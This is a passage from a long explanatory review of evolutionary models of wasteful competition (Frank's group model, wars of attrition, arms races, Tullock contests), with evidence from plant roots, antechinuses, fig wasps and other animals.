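When each competitor bears the loss from its own effort, the stable effort never exceeds half of its resources, however large the group. Frank similarly adds a personal loss to the shared damage. If a unit of effort reduces the competitor's own vigour by the same fraction as it reduces the group's output, the stable effort among ten unrelated competitors falls from 90% to 45%.

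Changing the shape of the costs and benefits has less effect. Rankin and colleagues note that the benefits of competing often diminish, since an animal with an enormous territory cannot use all of it. If an individual's share rose only with the square root of its effort, ten unrelated competitors would spend 82% of their resources on competing instead of 90%. If mild competition did little harm and intense competition did a lot, so that productivity was 1 − Z², they would keep 18% of their potential output instead of 10%. But a very large group would still waste nearly everything in both cases, because each competitor would bear almost none of the damage it caused.

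Frank's model also assumes that groups compete with other groups. A member of a group that wastes 90% of its output falls behind members of thriftier groups, and nothing else in the model restrains competitive effort. If one group makes up the entire population, the factor 1 − Z is the same for everybody, so it doesn't affect who leaves more descendants. The members who compete hardest then leave the most, and effort rises towards 1 even if the group has only two members. Kinship doesn't restrain effort in this case either, because relatives compete only with one another.

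The model also leaves out any way for members to suppress one another's competition, although such policing can evolve.

### Contests that the more persistent animal wins

In Frank's model every competitor gets some share, but many contests have one winner, and in some the winner is the animal that gives up last. Maynard Smith (1974) analysed these contests, which biologists now call wars of attrition, in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. Two animals display at each other without fighting, and both use up resources every minute until one leaves.

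Suppose two birds want the same territory. The winner will raise 6 young there and the loser will raise 4 somewhere worse, so winning is worth 2 young. Each bird can raise 0.1 fewer young for each hour of display.

No fixed waiting time is stable. If all birds held out for 8 hours, one that held out slightly longer would win every contest. If all held out for more than 10 hours, each would win 2 young only half the time and on average lose more than it gained, so a bird that left at once would do better.

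The ESS is to give up at random. Staying another hour takes 0.1 young and brings 2 if the opponent leaves during that hour, so it is worth exactly nothing if the opponent has about a 5% chance of leaving. If opponents were likelier to leave than that, more persistent birds would spread, and if they were less likely, less persistent ones would. At the ESS, the chance is therefore the same in every hour, no matter how long the contest has lasted. In Maynard Smith's notation, if winning is worth v, the animals choose how much to pay from the distribution

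p(x) = (1/v)e^(−x/v)

The two birds contesting the territory are each prepared to stay for an average of 20 hours. The contest ends as soon as either leaves, so it lasts 10 hours on average, and each bird loses an average of 1 of its young. Together they lose an average of 2, which equals the full value of the territory. In about one contest in seven, each bird loses more than the territory was worth.

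Maynard Smith pointed out that it seems odd for contestants to use up the whole value of a prize in competing for it. If the prize were food and they used all its energy to win it, they would starve. But the value of winning is the difference between winning and losing, and an animal that loses a meal can look for another. If winning is worth 2 extra young, and two birds raise an average of 4 young each after a contest instead of 5 without one, the contest wastes the whole value of the prize but only a fifth of the young they would otherwise have raised.

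The fraction of its resources that an organism is selected to spend on rivalry rises as the loser's prospects get worse. If the losing bird had nowhere else to breed, winning would be worth 6 young. The two birds would raise an average of 3 each if they settled the matter without a contest, and the contest would reduce that average to zero.

Animals can avoid the waste if they can tell their roles apart. Suppose the first bird to arrive is always prepared to hold out for longer than the prize is worth, and the second always leaves. Both birds then keep the full average of 5. Maynard Smith showed that this rule is also an ESS, even if the first bird is no stronger, because a latecomer that stayed would have to outlast an opponent prepared to lose more than 2 young for a gain of 2. The reverse rule would be equally stable, so the argument does not explain why the first bird should stay rather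 than the second.

Maynard Smith's model also predicts that animals should not reveal when they are about to give up, since an opponent that knew this could wait. He compared this prediction with an earlier study of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. These results fit the model, but they do not measure how much of the prize's value the fish used up in the contest.

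Some conflicts may end with almost no fighting because both sides are able to fight. *Resolution of evolutionary conflicts* (Härdling, Smith and colleagues, 2001) models two parties that prefer different outcomes, such as a parent and offspring that differ over how much care the parent gives. Fights become fiercer and more frequent as a party pushes the outcome further in its own favour. This changes which outcome is best for the stronger party, until both prefer the same compromise. In the example, the offspring then get an intermediate amount of care and do not beg.

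### Contests that the better-armed animal wins

A bird in a war of attrition can stop spending resources on the contest by giving up. An animal that grows a large body or heavy horns has spent those resources before it meets a rival, and the amount is the same whichever rival it meets. Parker (1983), in *Arms races in evolution*, analysed a game with this kind of advance spending, in which the better-armed animal wins without a serious fight.

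If animals could grow weapons of an exact size, no size would be stable. Suppose the prize is worth 10 offspring and everyone has the same weapons. Each animal wins half its contests and gains 5 offspring on average, minus the offspring it forgoes by growing weapons. An animal with slightly larger weapons wins every contest and gains nearly 5 more, so selection favors larger weapons. Once weapons take more than 5 offspring's worth of resources, an animal with none does better, even though it loses every contest. Small weapons can then beat no weapons, and the escalation starts again.

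Random variation can stop this cycle. Two animals that invest equally may end up with different weapons because one had better food or fewer parasites. A little more investment then raises an animal's chance of winning only slightly, whereas without variation it would raise that chance from one half to one. Parker showed that an ESS can usually exist under these conditions, at the level of investment where the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra resources used.

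An invented example shows how the stable weapon size depends on the amount of variation. Suppose weapons of size x use 0.05x² offspring's worth of resources, so that each further unit of size uses more than the last. If another unit raises the chance of beating an equal by 4 percentage points, it is worth 0.4 offspring, and the stable size is 4, which uses 0.8 offspring's worth of resources. If the variation is halved, another unit raises the chance by 8 points. The stable size then doubles to 8, and the weapons use 3.2 of the 5 offspring that an animal wins on average. If the variation is halved again, weapons of size 16 would use 12.8 offspring's worth. An unarmed animal would do better, so there is no ESS.

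The result also depends on how the resources needed for each extra unit of size change as weapons get larger. If every unit took the same amount, the size of the weapons would not affect whether the next unit was worth growing, so nothing in the example would keep them at an intermediate size.

In a second version of the game, Parker multiplied the prize by the animal's chance of surviving to claim it. He thought this version suited males competing for females, since weapons endanger a male by making him slower or hungrier. It predicts that males will take greater risks where fewer of them hold all the females. If half of all males breed, weapons that add 2 percentage points to a male's chance of breeding increase that chance by 4%. If one male in ten breeds, the same 2 points increase it by 20%, so the weapons benefit him even if they reduce his chance of survival by almost 17%. Males should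 therefore be larger and better armed, relative to females, in species with larger harems.

*Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition* (Kisdi, 1999) gives a general condition for where such a race stops. Weapons get larger as long as another unit of weaponry reduces the competition its bearer suffers by a larger percentage than it reduces the population's growth rate in the absence of competition. If that growth rate falls linearly with weapon size, the stopping point has the same form as the stable height in the toy model of trees.

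This condition explains why selection is unlikely to make an organism devote all its resources to rivalry. When little growth is left, any fixed reduction is a large percentage of it. Kisdi shows that if growth would reach zero at some weapon size, the race must stop before that size. The exception is when the reduction in growth shrinks in proportion to the growth that remains. If each unit of weapon size removes 5% of the remaining growth and reduces competition by 10%, selection always favours the next unit. After 50 units, less than 8% of the original growth rate remains and selection still favours larger weapons, while the population shrinks towards zero.

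This assumes that rivals differ only slightly. A much smaller, lightly armed mutant may do well in a heavily armed population, as a short plant may do under tall trees. In some of Kisdi's simulations, one population split into lightly and heavily armed types, and the lightly armed type then split again.

### Contests in which effort buys a share

The models so far treat the number of rivals and the importance of small differences separately. A formula that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 combines them. Tullock was interested in lobbying, but the formula also fits animals or plants that compete for a resource. If n contestants spend x₁, x₂ and so on, the share that goes to contestant i is

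share = xᵢᵏ / (x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ + … + xₙᵏ)

The exponent k measures how decisive effort is. When k is 1, an organism that spends twice as much as its rival gets twice the rival's share of the prize. When k is 2, it gets four times the rival's share, and when k is 0, effort makes no difference. The share can also represent the chance of winning the whole prize.

Suppose each contestant spends whatever gives it the best return, given what the others spend. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, gives the result for a prize of value V:

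total spending = k × V × (n − 1)/n

When k is 1, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. Frank's model gives the same percentages for groups of strangers. In both models, each of n contestants already holds 1/n of the prize, and any effort that goes into taking from its own share is wasted.

| Number of contestants | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
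| 2 | 25% | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 38% | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| ESS when the contestants are the whole population | 50% | 100% | 110% |

The last row comes from *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003). If the contestants are the entire population, their combined spending at the ESS is k × V, however many there are. Selection then pushes spending above the level that would serve each contestant best, because a contestant that harms itself still gains on its rivals if it harms them more.

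Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100, with k at 1. If each spends 25, each keeps 25 after subtracting its spending. If one raises its spending to 50, it gets two thirds of the prize, and what it keeps falls from 25 to 16.7. But its rival keeps only 8.3. The bigger spender therefore leaves twice as many descendants as its rival, and its type spreads. Spending keeps rising in this way until both spend 50 and neither keeps anything.

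When k is above 1, the contestants together spend more than the prize is worth. With k at 1.1, four contestants each spend 27.5 to win 25. If one spent nothing, it would avoid this loss of 2.5, but the other three would then win 33.3 each, for a net gain of 5.8, and it would end up behind them.

This effect is large only in a small population. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, show that the ESS effort in a population of n is n/(n − 1) times the self-interested effort. Spending therefore doubles between two rivals but rises by only about 1% among a hundred, because harming one rival in a large population mostly helps everyone else. They also show that if entering a contest uses resources, total spending can exceed the prize even when k is below 1, because selection favours entering too often as well as spending too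 much.

Economists disagree about whether to call this overspending. Leininger, who helped to derive the result, later argued that the stake is larger than the prize because a contestant that loses also falls behind the winner. On this reading, the stake is n/(n − 1) times the prize, and spending never exceeds that. The predicted spending is the same, but the contestants are competing for survival as well as for the prize. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts the usual account of how the result arises, in which contestants copy whoever did best, even when copying leaves them with a loss. With a more plausible rule for copying, spending may settle at the full value of the prize rather than above it.

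Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, tested the prediction with 336 students. They competed in groups of four for a prize of 100, with k = 1. After each round there was a 10% chance that a new player would replace one of the four. The player replaced was the lowest earner in half of the 24 sessions and was chosen at random in the other half. Self-interested players are predicted to spend 18.75 each, while the ESS is to spend 25. Once three players had been replaced, those in the sessions that removed the lowest earner spent 25.0 on average.

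But players who faced random replacement spent even more, 27.7 on average, and their spending varied more. So selection lowered spending to the ESS, whereas the theory predicts that selection would raise it. The result supports the ESS as a prediction of how much players spend when relative performance matters. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because these players could adjust their spending as they went and had a calculator that compared their expected earnings with their rivals'.

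Spending a whole prize is still different from spending everything one has. The Tullock formula subtracts the cost from the prize. For a tree, the cost of the trunk reduces what it can make out of the light it wins, so the two multiply. In a very large group where each individual pays for its own effort, fitness is then proportional to

zᵏ × (1 − z)

which is highest when z is k/(k + 1). With k at 1, this is the 50% in the earlier table. With k at 3 it is 75%, and with k at 9 it is 90%. The height game gives the same answer. In the toy model's 55-metre stand, 1% more height brings 11% more light, so k is effectively 11, and the trees put eleven twelfths of their budget into their trunks, or 92%. An organism that pays for its own rivalry thus comes close to total commitment only if tiny differences in effort make a very large difference to what it wins.

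### Component and collapsing tragedies

Whether a tragedy will be a component one, which the group survives, or a collapsing one cannot be predicted from these percentages alone. Rankin and colleagues point out that the resource at risk can be something that already existed, such as food, or something that the members create by cooperating or by not competing. A stand of short plants, for example, is a resource created by not competing.

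How much waste a population can sustain depends on how many offspring its members could produce without rivalry. Suppose each could leave 5. In Frank's model, unrelated individuals in groups of two would still leave 2.5 each, and their population could grow. In groups of ten, they would waste 90% of their resources and leave 0.5 each, so their population would shrink. If each could leave 50 without rivalry, they would still leave 5 each after the same 90% waste, and their population would not shrink.

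A shrinking population may stop shrinking if its groups also get smaller. With five strangers to a group, r rises to 0.2 and each member leaves 1 offspring, just enough to replace itself. But restraint must evolve before the population dies out.

The same behaviour can produce either kind of tragedy. In *Melipona* bees, so many larvae develop into queens that the colony is short of workers, but it survives. In the Cape honey bee, workers may stop helping and reproduce instead, and the colony collapses. Of the published cases that Rankin and colleagues list, twelve stop short of collapse and two do not, though one of those two is only a theoretical prediction. Collapsed groups are hard to find, so collapse is probably underrepresented in this list.

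### A test with plant roots

Experimenters can measure the waste directly in roots, because they can give a plant a neighbour without changing the amount of soil per plant. Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, did this with soybeans in a greenhouse. They grew some plants alone and others in pairs that shared twice the space and twice the nutrients.

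Their model predicts that plants that share soil will grow too many roots. Suppose the average unit of root in a container takes up 3 units of nutrients, but the soil is so full of roots that another unit of root would raise the total uptake by only 1. A plant on its own would gain 1 from the extra root. One of two equal plants would gain 2, because it would also take 1 unit that its neighbour would have had. One of ten equal plants would gain 2.8. A plant that shares its soil therefore keeps growing roots after a plant on its own would have stopped.

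The soybeans that shared soil grew 85% more root mass than those that did not. They also produced fewer seeds:

| | Own soil | Shared soil |
|---|---|---|
| Pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight per seed | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |

Multiplying these figures gives 3.3 grams of seed for a plant with its own soil and 2.6 grams for one that shared, a loss of about 23%. Total plant mass did not differ, so the sharing plants put a smaller fraction of their mass into seeds. This is a component tragedy, but the plants were far from committing all their resources to rivalry, because each plant builds its roots from its own resources and additional roots bring in less and less.

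The main criticism is that a sharing plant could send its roots through twice as much soil, although the amount of soil per plant was the same. Plants may grow more roots in a larger space whether or not they have a neighbour. In *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007) examined this by growing two oat plants in a pot with a plastic partition between them, a mesh partition or none. To some pots they added activated carbon, which absorbs the chemicals that roots release.

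The oats did equally well with and without root competition, so there was no tragedy of the commons. Semchenko and colleagues also found that chemicals from a plant's own roots seemed to hold back root growth in partitioned pots. When carbon removed these chemicals, partitioned plants did better than plants with a competitor. They suggested that a plant sharing a pot may have more room to grow before it inhibits itself, and may place its roots less efficiently in the larger volume, either of which could look like an arms race.

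These explanations are hard to separate. To give two plants twice the nutrients of one, an experimenter must double either the amount of soil or its nutrient concentration, and plants can respond to both. Researchers have therefore tried to correct for the difference statistically. Chen, During and colleagues (2015), in *Corrections for rooting volume and plant size reveal negative effects*, found that after such corrections, pea plants put less into roots when they had a neighbour, the opposite of what the soybeans did.

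Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, defends the original design. In his view, the plants with their own soil are meant to show how much root is best for a given volume, not how a plant behaves when alone. If two plants sharing two containers' worth of soil grow more root than two plants with one container each, they have grown too much for their joint good. Cabal reconstructed the soybean model with numbers that reproduce its published results. In this model, a plant with its own soil grows 2.62 units of root, one that shares with a neighbour grows 3.02, and one that shares with nine others 3.40. Each sharing plant's roots are less dense than those of a plant on its own because they spread over a larger space, but the total amount of root is still too high.

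This answers the objection only if the separate plants grew the best amount of root. If their own chemicals stunted them, they are a poor standard for comparison. The loss of seed is harder to explain this way, since the supposedly stunted plants yielded more. But badly placed roots in a large container, rather than a neighbour, could still have caused the loss. Growing a plant alone in a double container would help to distinguish the two causes.

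Cabal also questions what the soybeans were responding to. He argues that a plant need only respond to the nutrients around it, which a neighbour happens to deplete, just as a herdsman can overgraze a common without thinking about the other herdsmen. Many researchers have assumed instead that plants detect a rival's roots and grow more of their own in reply. Another experiment supports Cabal's argument for soybeans. A mesh between two plants let chemical signals pass but largely prevented each plant from taking the other's nutrients, and the plants did not respond to each other. Cabal proposes growing single plants and draining nutrients from the soil at different rates to imitate a neighbour's uptake.

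On this account, the extra roots are a flexible response and not the product of an arms race. An arms race could also have left plants with too many roots even when they grow alone. If it did, the plants with their own soil were already wasting resources, and the total loss of seed is greater than 23%.

### When the models predict total commitment

The models predict that rivalry will take everything, or nearly everything, in these cases:

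- **Others bear the damage.** Competitors belong to large groups of strangers, so each suffers almost none of the harm it does.
- **The group is the whole population.** Competitors share the damage equally, and there are no thriftier groups for them to fall behind.
- **Losers get nothing.** Winning is worth an animal's entire reproduction, and rivals compete until they have used up the value of winning.
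- **Tiny advantages decide the outcome.** Competitors pay for their own effort, but slightly more effort wins far more of the prize, chance rarely changes the result, and staying out leaves no offspring.
- **The next step always looks cheap.** Each increase in effort takes a smaller percentage of what remains than it adds to success, however little remains.

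## Animals that spend everything on competing for mates

In the models so far, an organism divides its resources between competing with rivals and turning what it wins into offspring. An animal that can live for several breeding seasons can also spend resources on surviving to compete again. A few animals save nothing for later seasons. The best-studied are the antechinuses, small insect-eating marsupials from Australia, whose males all die after their first mating season.

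### The antechinus die-off

Male antechinuses mate when they are about 11 months old, in a season that lasts from a few days to about three weeks. A single copulation can take 12 to 14 hours. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) describes how testosterone rises at maturity and sets off a surge of stress hormones that the male's body fails to switch off. The male burns his own muscle and can keep searching and mating with little food or sleep. But his immune system collapses, his tissues break down, he bleeds internally, and he dies at about the same time as every other male in the population.

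Males die regardless of how often they have mated, so exhaustion is not the direct cause. Males also stop making sperm about a month before the season and mate with what they have stored. A male that outlived the season would be sterile, so once mating starts, holding back would not help him father offspring later. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez suggest that stopping sperm production early helps a male release his whole supply in one burst and swamp his rivals' sperm.

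For *Semelparous marsupials reduce sleep for sex* (2024), Zaid, Rainsford and colleagues fitted motion sensors to 15 captive dusky antechinuses. The ten males became more active and slept less in the breeding season, and one cut his sleep by more than half. The five females did not change. Males whose testosterone rose most also increased their activity most, even though each lived alone, with no rivals to fight or females to court.

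Eight of these ten males outlived the season. The two that died were not the ones that had lost the most sleep, so Zaid and colleagues doubt that sleep loss kills the males and suspect some unknown trigger in the wild. Their result is hard to reconcile with Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez's statement that only castrated males can survive. The hormones may make a male more vulnerable without being enough to kill him.

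### Why males give up a second season

In *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals*, Fisher, Dickman and colleagues (2013) argued that the die-off of males after mating results from competition between them. They compared 52 species of insect-eating marsupials, in which male survival after mating ranges from fairly good to zero. Television documentaries have often presented the die-off instead as a sacrifice that leaves more food for the young.

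Their explanation is that where insects peak at the same time every year, females do best if their young are weaned at the peak. The females therefore all become fertile within a short period, and males have to compete for them all at once. Consistent with this, the comparison found that breeding seasons were shorter where the insect supply was more predictable, and that fewer males survived in species with shorter seasons. Males also survived less well in species with larger testes and longer copulations, both signs that sperm from several males compete inside the same female.

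These are mostly correlations, as National Geographic noted, but an earlier field experiment with brown antechinuses supports part of the argument. Females that mated with several males had more descendants over their lifetimes, because the males with the most competitive sperm fathered the young that survived best. Selection therefore favors females that mate with several males, which intensifies the competition that kills the males.

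The main disagreement is over whether males already had poor odds of surviving to a second season before they evolved to put everything into the first. The ecologist Truman Young told National Geographic that they may have, which would have made the all-out effort easier to evolve. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez reject this for antechinuses. Females can live for two years and breed twice, and males share the females' nests and home ranges, so nothing in the environment should kill males in particular. This evidence is good but not conclusive, since male dusky antechinuses are nearly twice as heavy as females and may find it harder to feed themselves. The claim that the sexes share home ranges also fits poorly with one of Fisher's arguments against the sacrifice story, that males usually live outside the females' home ranges and so would not eat their own offspring's food.

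An invented example shows how both explanations could work. Suppose a male would father 10 young this season if he put all his resources into mating, or 8 in later seasons if he put in none. Suppose also that each tenth of his resources he spends now reduces his later young by 0.8.

If mating effort has diminishing returns, so that the number of young a male fathers this season rises with the square root of his effort, he does best to spend 39%. He then fathers 6.25 young now and can expect 4.9 later, about 11.1 in total. He should spend everything only if spending nothing now would give him 5 or fewer young later.

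If the returns instead accelerate, so that the number of young this season rises with the square of his effort, spending half brings 2.5 young now and 4 later. That is fewer than the 8 he would have later by spending nothing, or the 10 he would have now by spending everything, so he should spend everything. A contest that gives little to anyone who holds back can therefore favour total commitment, just as a poor future can. Long copulations that block rivals, in a season of a few days, may well be such a contest. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez think so, though they add that nobody has thoroughly tested this explanation with animal data.

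For most animals that breed only once, some researchers favour the explanation that the animals are unlikely to survive to breed again anyway. Pacific salmon, for example, swim up rivers to spawn and have little chance of surviving to repeat the journey. Salmon species that die after spawning use more than 70% of their energy reserves, while related species that can spawn again use less than 60%. Male sockeye use nearly all their fat but only about a third of their protein, because a fish that burned much more muscle could not finish the journey. Much of this energy goes into swimming upstream rather than competing with other males.

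Spending everything on mating is rare. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found reports of animals breeding only once in about 5,000 of the million named species, and reports of only the males doing so in about 30. Several of those 30 are spiders. A male redback spider somersaults into the female's jaws while mating. If she eats him, he transfers sperm for longer and she is less likely to mate again.

### What weapons take from the rest of the body

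Most males that compete for mates keep some resources in reserve, although their weapons can be enormous. A male fiddler crab's large claw can make up nearly half of his body weight. A male tuberous bushcricket's testes make up about 14% of his. A red deer stag's antlers are a much smaller fraction of his weight, but he sheds them and grows a new pair every year.

A weapon's weight is only a rough guide to how much of its resources an animal devotes to rivalry. A kilogram of muscle takes more energy to maintain than a kilogram of shell, and some animals also use their claws to feed. Researchers therefore also look at what else an animal loses when it grows a weapon.

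The biologist Douglas Emlen studied how horns affect the growth of other body parts in dung beetles in 2001. A growing horn takes material from the parts developing next to it, so horns at the front of the head came with smaller antennae, horns at the back of the head with smaller eyes, and horns on the thorax with smaller wings. How much a horn disadvantages a beetle therefore depends on how the beetle lives. Smaller eyes, for example, are a greater disadvantage for a species that flies at night.

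Such correlations can mislead, because a well-fed beetle may have both a large horn and large eyes. Removing the weapon avoids this problem. Leaf-footed bugs fight with enlarged hind legs, which young bugs can shed and do not regrow. *Loss of Paired Weapons Leads to Larger Testes and a Lighter Load* reports that males that lost one hind leg grew testes 9.2% heavier than those of intact males. Males that lost both had testes another 21.1% heavier, or about 32% heavier than those of intact males. The researchers found no general trade-off between weapons and flight muscle, though males without hind legs had less weight to carry.

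Even this trade-off is not universal. *Juvenile leg autotomy predicts adult male morph in a New Zealand harvestman* lists species in which males with larger weapons do not have smaller testes, and others in which large males move with little difficulty. Where weapons and testes do trade off, some of the resources only shift from one kind of competition between males to another, so a bug with smaller legs and larger testes may be devoting just as much to beating other males.

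### Why duels favour larger weapons than scrambles

Emlen has also argued that large weapons evolve mainly where males fight one at a time. When two males face each other, the stronger one usually wins. In a scramble, several males rush at a female together, and a well-armed male may lose her to a smaller one that arrives first or slips past while he fights another rival. Dung beetles are his main example. Many species that fight in narrow tunnels have horns, but species that fight over balls of dung in the open usually have none.

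In the contest formula from the last section, a higher k makes effort more decisive. Suppose k is 4 in a duel, so that a male who invests twice as much in weapons as his opponent wins 16 times out of 17. If each male draws on the resources he needs for everything else to build his weapons, the stable share of resources invested in weapons is 67%. In a scramble between five males where k is only 0.5, a male who invests twice as much as a rival gets 1.4 times that rival's share of the matings, and the stable share falls to 29%.

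Duels favour weapons because they leave less to chance, not because they involve fewer rivals. If effort were as decisive among five males as in the duel, they would invest 76%, because each would have more to take from the others. The beetles fit this explanation, but tunnels are also easier to guard than open ground, so the comparison does not separate the effect of duels from the effect of easier guarding.

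The argument also applies only to weapons. Antechinus males compete in something close to a scramble, and they spend everything on endurance and sperm.

### How assessing a rival saves resources

A male that can judge his opponent can avoid fights he would probably lose. Suppose winning is worth 2 offspring and injuries from losing a fight take away 3. Two evenly matched males that fight each lose half an offspring on average. If both males can tell that one of them has an 80% chance of winning, the weaker male can expect to lose 2 offspring by fighting and nothing by leaving, so he leaves, and the stronger male gains 2 offspring without a fight.

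Many animals behave as though they make this judgement. Red deer stags roar at each other first, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has withdrawn. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes a model in which each stage of a contest gives better information but is harder on the animals, so only well-matched rivals reach the last one. Fights between males of a small cichlid fish broadly followed this pattern. It is less clear that animals compare themselves with their opponents. In many species, they may know only their own strength and give up when they tire.

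Assessment makes fighting cheaper, but it may make weapons larger. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, modelled duels in which males become less aggressive towards an opponent with a larger weapon. A large weapon then benefits its owner without a fight. In their model, weapons and bodies keep getting larger together if

honesty × response × threat > drawback

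Honesty is how well weapon size predicts body size, and response is how strongly males adjust their aggression to a difference in weapons. Threat is how much more dangerous an aggressive opponent becomes with each unit of body size, and drawback is how quickly natural selection against the weapon strengthens as the weapon grows. In one of the paper's examples, response is 0.4, threat is 0.2 and drawback is 0.05. When honesty is 0.4, the product of honesty, response and threat is 0.032, which is less than the drawback, and the weapons stop growing. Raising honesty to 0.8 increases the product to 0.064, and the weapons keep growing. Average aggression levels off in both cases.

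This runaway cannot continue forever in real animals. The model does not include a fixed supply of resources, so it does not predict what share of them an animal will put into weapons. In Parker's armament game, by contrast, escalation stops when more weaponry brings no net benefit. The runaway model does help explain a trend that Emlen described, in which weapons start small, sharp and dangerous and later become large, elaborate and better suited to display.

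### When animals should fight to the death

Retreating from a stronger rival pays only if the retreating animal has something to look forward to. In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar modelled contests in which two animals learn about each other as they fight, until one gives up or dies. They found that the result depends heavily on the value of the prize compared with the value of the future. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give their condition for fatal fighting as

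Vₒ/V < 1 − r

where V is the value of the prize, Vₒ is what the animal can expect outside the contest, and r is the relatedness of the contestants.

A simplified case with two unrelated males shows how a male's future prospects affect whether he should fight. The winner gains 10 offspring, and either male can expect 2 more later if he survives. Retreating is therefore worth 2 offspring, while fighting to the death is worth 12 multiplied by the chance of winning, or 6 in an even match. A male should fight unless his chance of winning is below one in six. If he could expect 12 later offspring instead, an even fight would bring him 11 on average, so he should retreat. If he could expect none, he should fight with any chance of winning, and he would gain nothing by finding out that his opponent was stronger.

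Fig wasps come close to this last case. In many species the males have no wings and spend their lives inside the fig where they hatched, mating with females before the females fly away. Some have armoured bodies and huge jaws that can cut off a rival's head. Males that lose fights rarely reproduce. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* takes the frequent killings as a sign that males do not give up even against stronger opponents. The paper contrasts fig wasps with damselflies, whose losing males can find alternatives.

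Fig wasp species also differ in how many females develop in each fig, which allows a better test. A male who can expect one more mating elsewhere in the fig should risk his life for a female if he has more than a 50% chance of winning. A male who can expect nine more should do so only if his chance is above 90%. Fighting should therefore be fiercer where females are few, and Leimar and McNamara report that injuries are more severe in those species. Male bowl and doily spiders also fight over females that are hard to find. Leimar and McNamara report that a version of Enquist and Leimar's model successfully predicted whether these contests would end in a fatal injury or a retreat.

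Fig wasps and honeybee queens also fight to the death, and their weapons remain suited to killing. Leimar and McNamara point out that the trend towards weapons for display is missing in species whose fights are truly dangerous.

### A short future is a different condition from low relatedness

In Frank's model of groups, relatedness determines how much the harm an individual does to others counts against it. Harm an animal does to itself matters more when it has more future reproduction to lose. Stags retreat from fights they would lose, even against unrelated rivals, because they may get another chance to mate. New honeybee queens are often sisters, but they fight until one is left because only one can inherit the colony. Selection favours an animal giving up its future when it would gain more now by doing so than that future is worth, and this can be true even when its rivals are close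 relatives.

Kinship may do little to prevent fatal fights. Under the condition for fatal fighting, if the future is worth a fifth of the prize, as in the example with 10 and 2 offspring, relatedness would have to exceed 0.8 to prevent them, and full brothers usually have a relatedness of only 0.5. Kinship should matter even less in fig wasps. West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that when a male spares his brother, the brother takes matings from other males in the same fig, who are on average just as closely related to the male who spared him. As expected, injuries across fig wasp species showed no significant relationship with the estimated relatedness of the males.

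Kinship can still prevent a fight that might destroy what the rivals are competing for. When a colony of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, the workers raise a few replacements, and only one can survive. The replacements are full sisters with a relatedness (r) of 0.75, higher than that of full sisters in most animals, because ant fathers pass identical genes to all their daughters. Although a younger queen has almost no chance of breeding elsewhere, she usually gives way to the first-born, and the workers eventually kill her.

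Cronin and Monnin calculate when giving way is better than fighting. If the younger queen dies and her sister inherits the colony, the younger queen gains 0.75 of its value through her sister's offspring. If she fights an equal opponent and one of them survives, she gains 0.875 on average, halfway between 1 for winning and 0.75 for losing. But both queens may die of their wounds, leaving her with nothing. If that happens in more than one fight in seven, she does better to give way.

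Nobody knows how often such fights would kill both queens. The younger queens also held back in an experiment where the first-born had lost a jaw and could not bite properly. Cronin and Monnin suggest that sisters usually differ too little in strength for selection to have favoured checking. They also do not rule out that the workers, who control how much food a growing queen gets, influence whether she fights.

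## What holds rivalry back, and what happens when nothing does

In Frank's model, ten unrelated competitors destroy 90% of what their group could produce, but many real groups seem to waste far less. This may be because competing brings diminishing returns, because neighbours are related, or because group members suppress one another's competition. Competition may also ease as numbers fall, and less wasteful groups may outcompete wasteful ones. Each of these limits can fail, and some models predict that a population without them will evolve to extinction.

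### Diminishing returns

Making competition more harmful does not by itself reduce the waste. In *Diminishing returns in social evolution*, Foster (2004) imagines two species of meerkat. In one, each act of competition does twice as much damage to the colony as in the other. Selection makes the meerkats of that species compete half as often, so colonies of both species lose the same amount.

The waste falls if each extra unit of effort brings a smaller reward than the last. In Frank's model, a group of five strangers keeps 20% of its potential output. If half the maximum effort already brings 87.5% of the maximum benefit, the group keeps 43% under one of the curves that Foster uses for such cases. A hundred strangers keep 15% instead of 1%, so the effect is weaker in large groups but still makes a difference.

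Foster's best example is the vampire bat. A bat that has fed will often give blood to roost-mates that found none. Gerald Wilkinson had measured how long bats survive on different amounts of blood, and Foster fitted a curve to the results. On this curve, a bat that gives away a fifth of its meal loses less than 1% of the meal's benefit. A starving bat that receives that fifth gets nearly half the benefit of a full meal.

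About one vampire bat in five fails to feed on a given night, so the group does best if the others give away about a fifth of the blood they collect. In Foster's model, a group with a relatedness of only 0.05 reaches about 98% of its best possible performance. Average relatedness in real roosts is higher, between 0.08 and 0.1. The 98% figure is calculated, not measured in roosts, and it assumes that a bat's reproduction depends on how long it can go without food.

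Foster also shows that accelerating returns make the waste worse. That fits the antechinus, whose mating season is so short that a male probably gains little by holding back.

### Kinship and local interaction

Competition among relatives harms individuals that are likely to carry the same competitive trait. In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) separate selection within families from selection between them. The most competitive offspring in each family do best, so selection within families favours competition. But families with many competitive offspring produce less, so selection between families opposes it. This opposing selection is twice as strong among full siblings as among half-siblings. Competitive effort settles at 50% in families of full siblings and 75% in families of half-siblings, as Frank's formula predicts.

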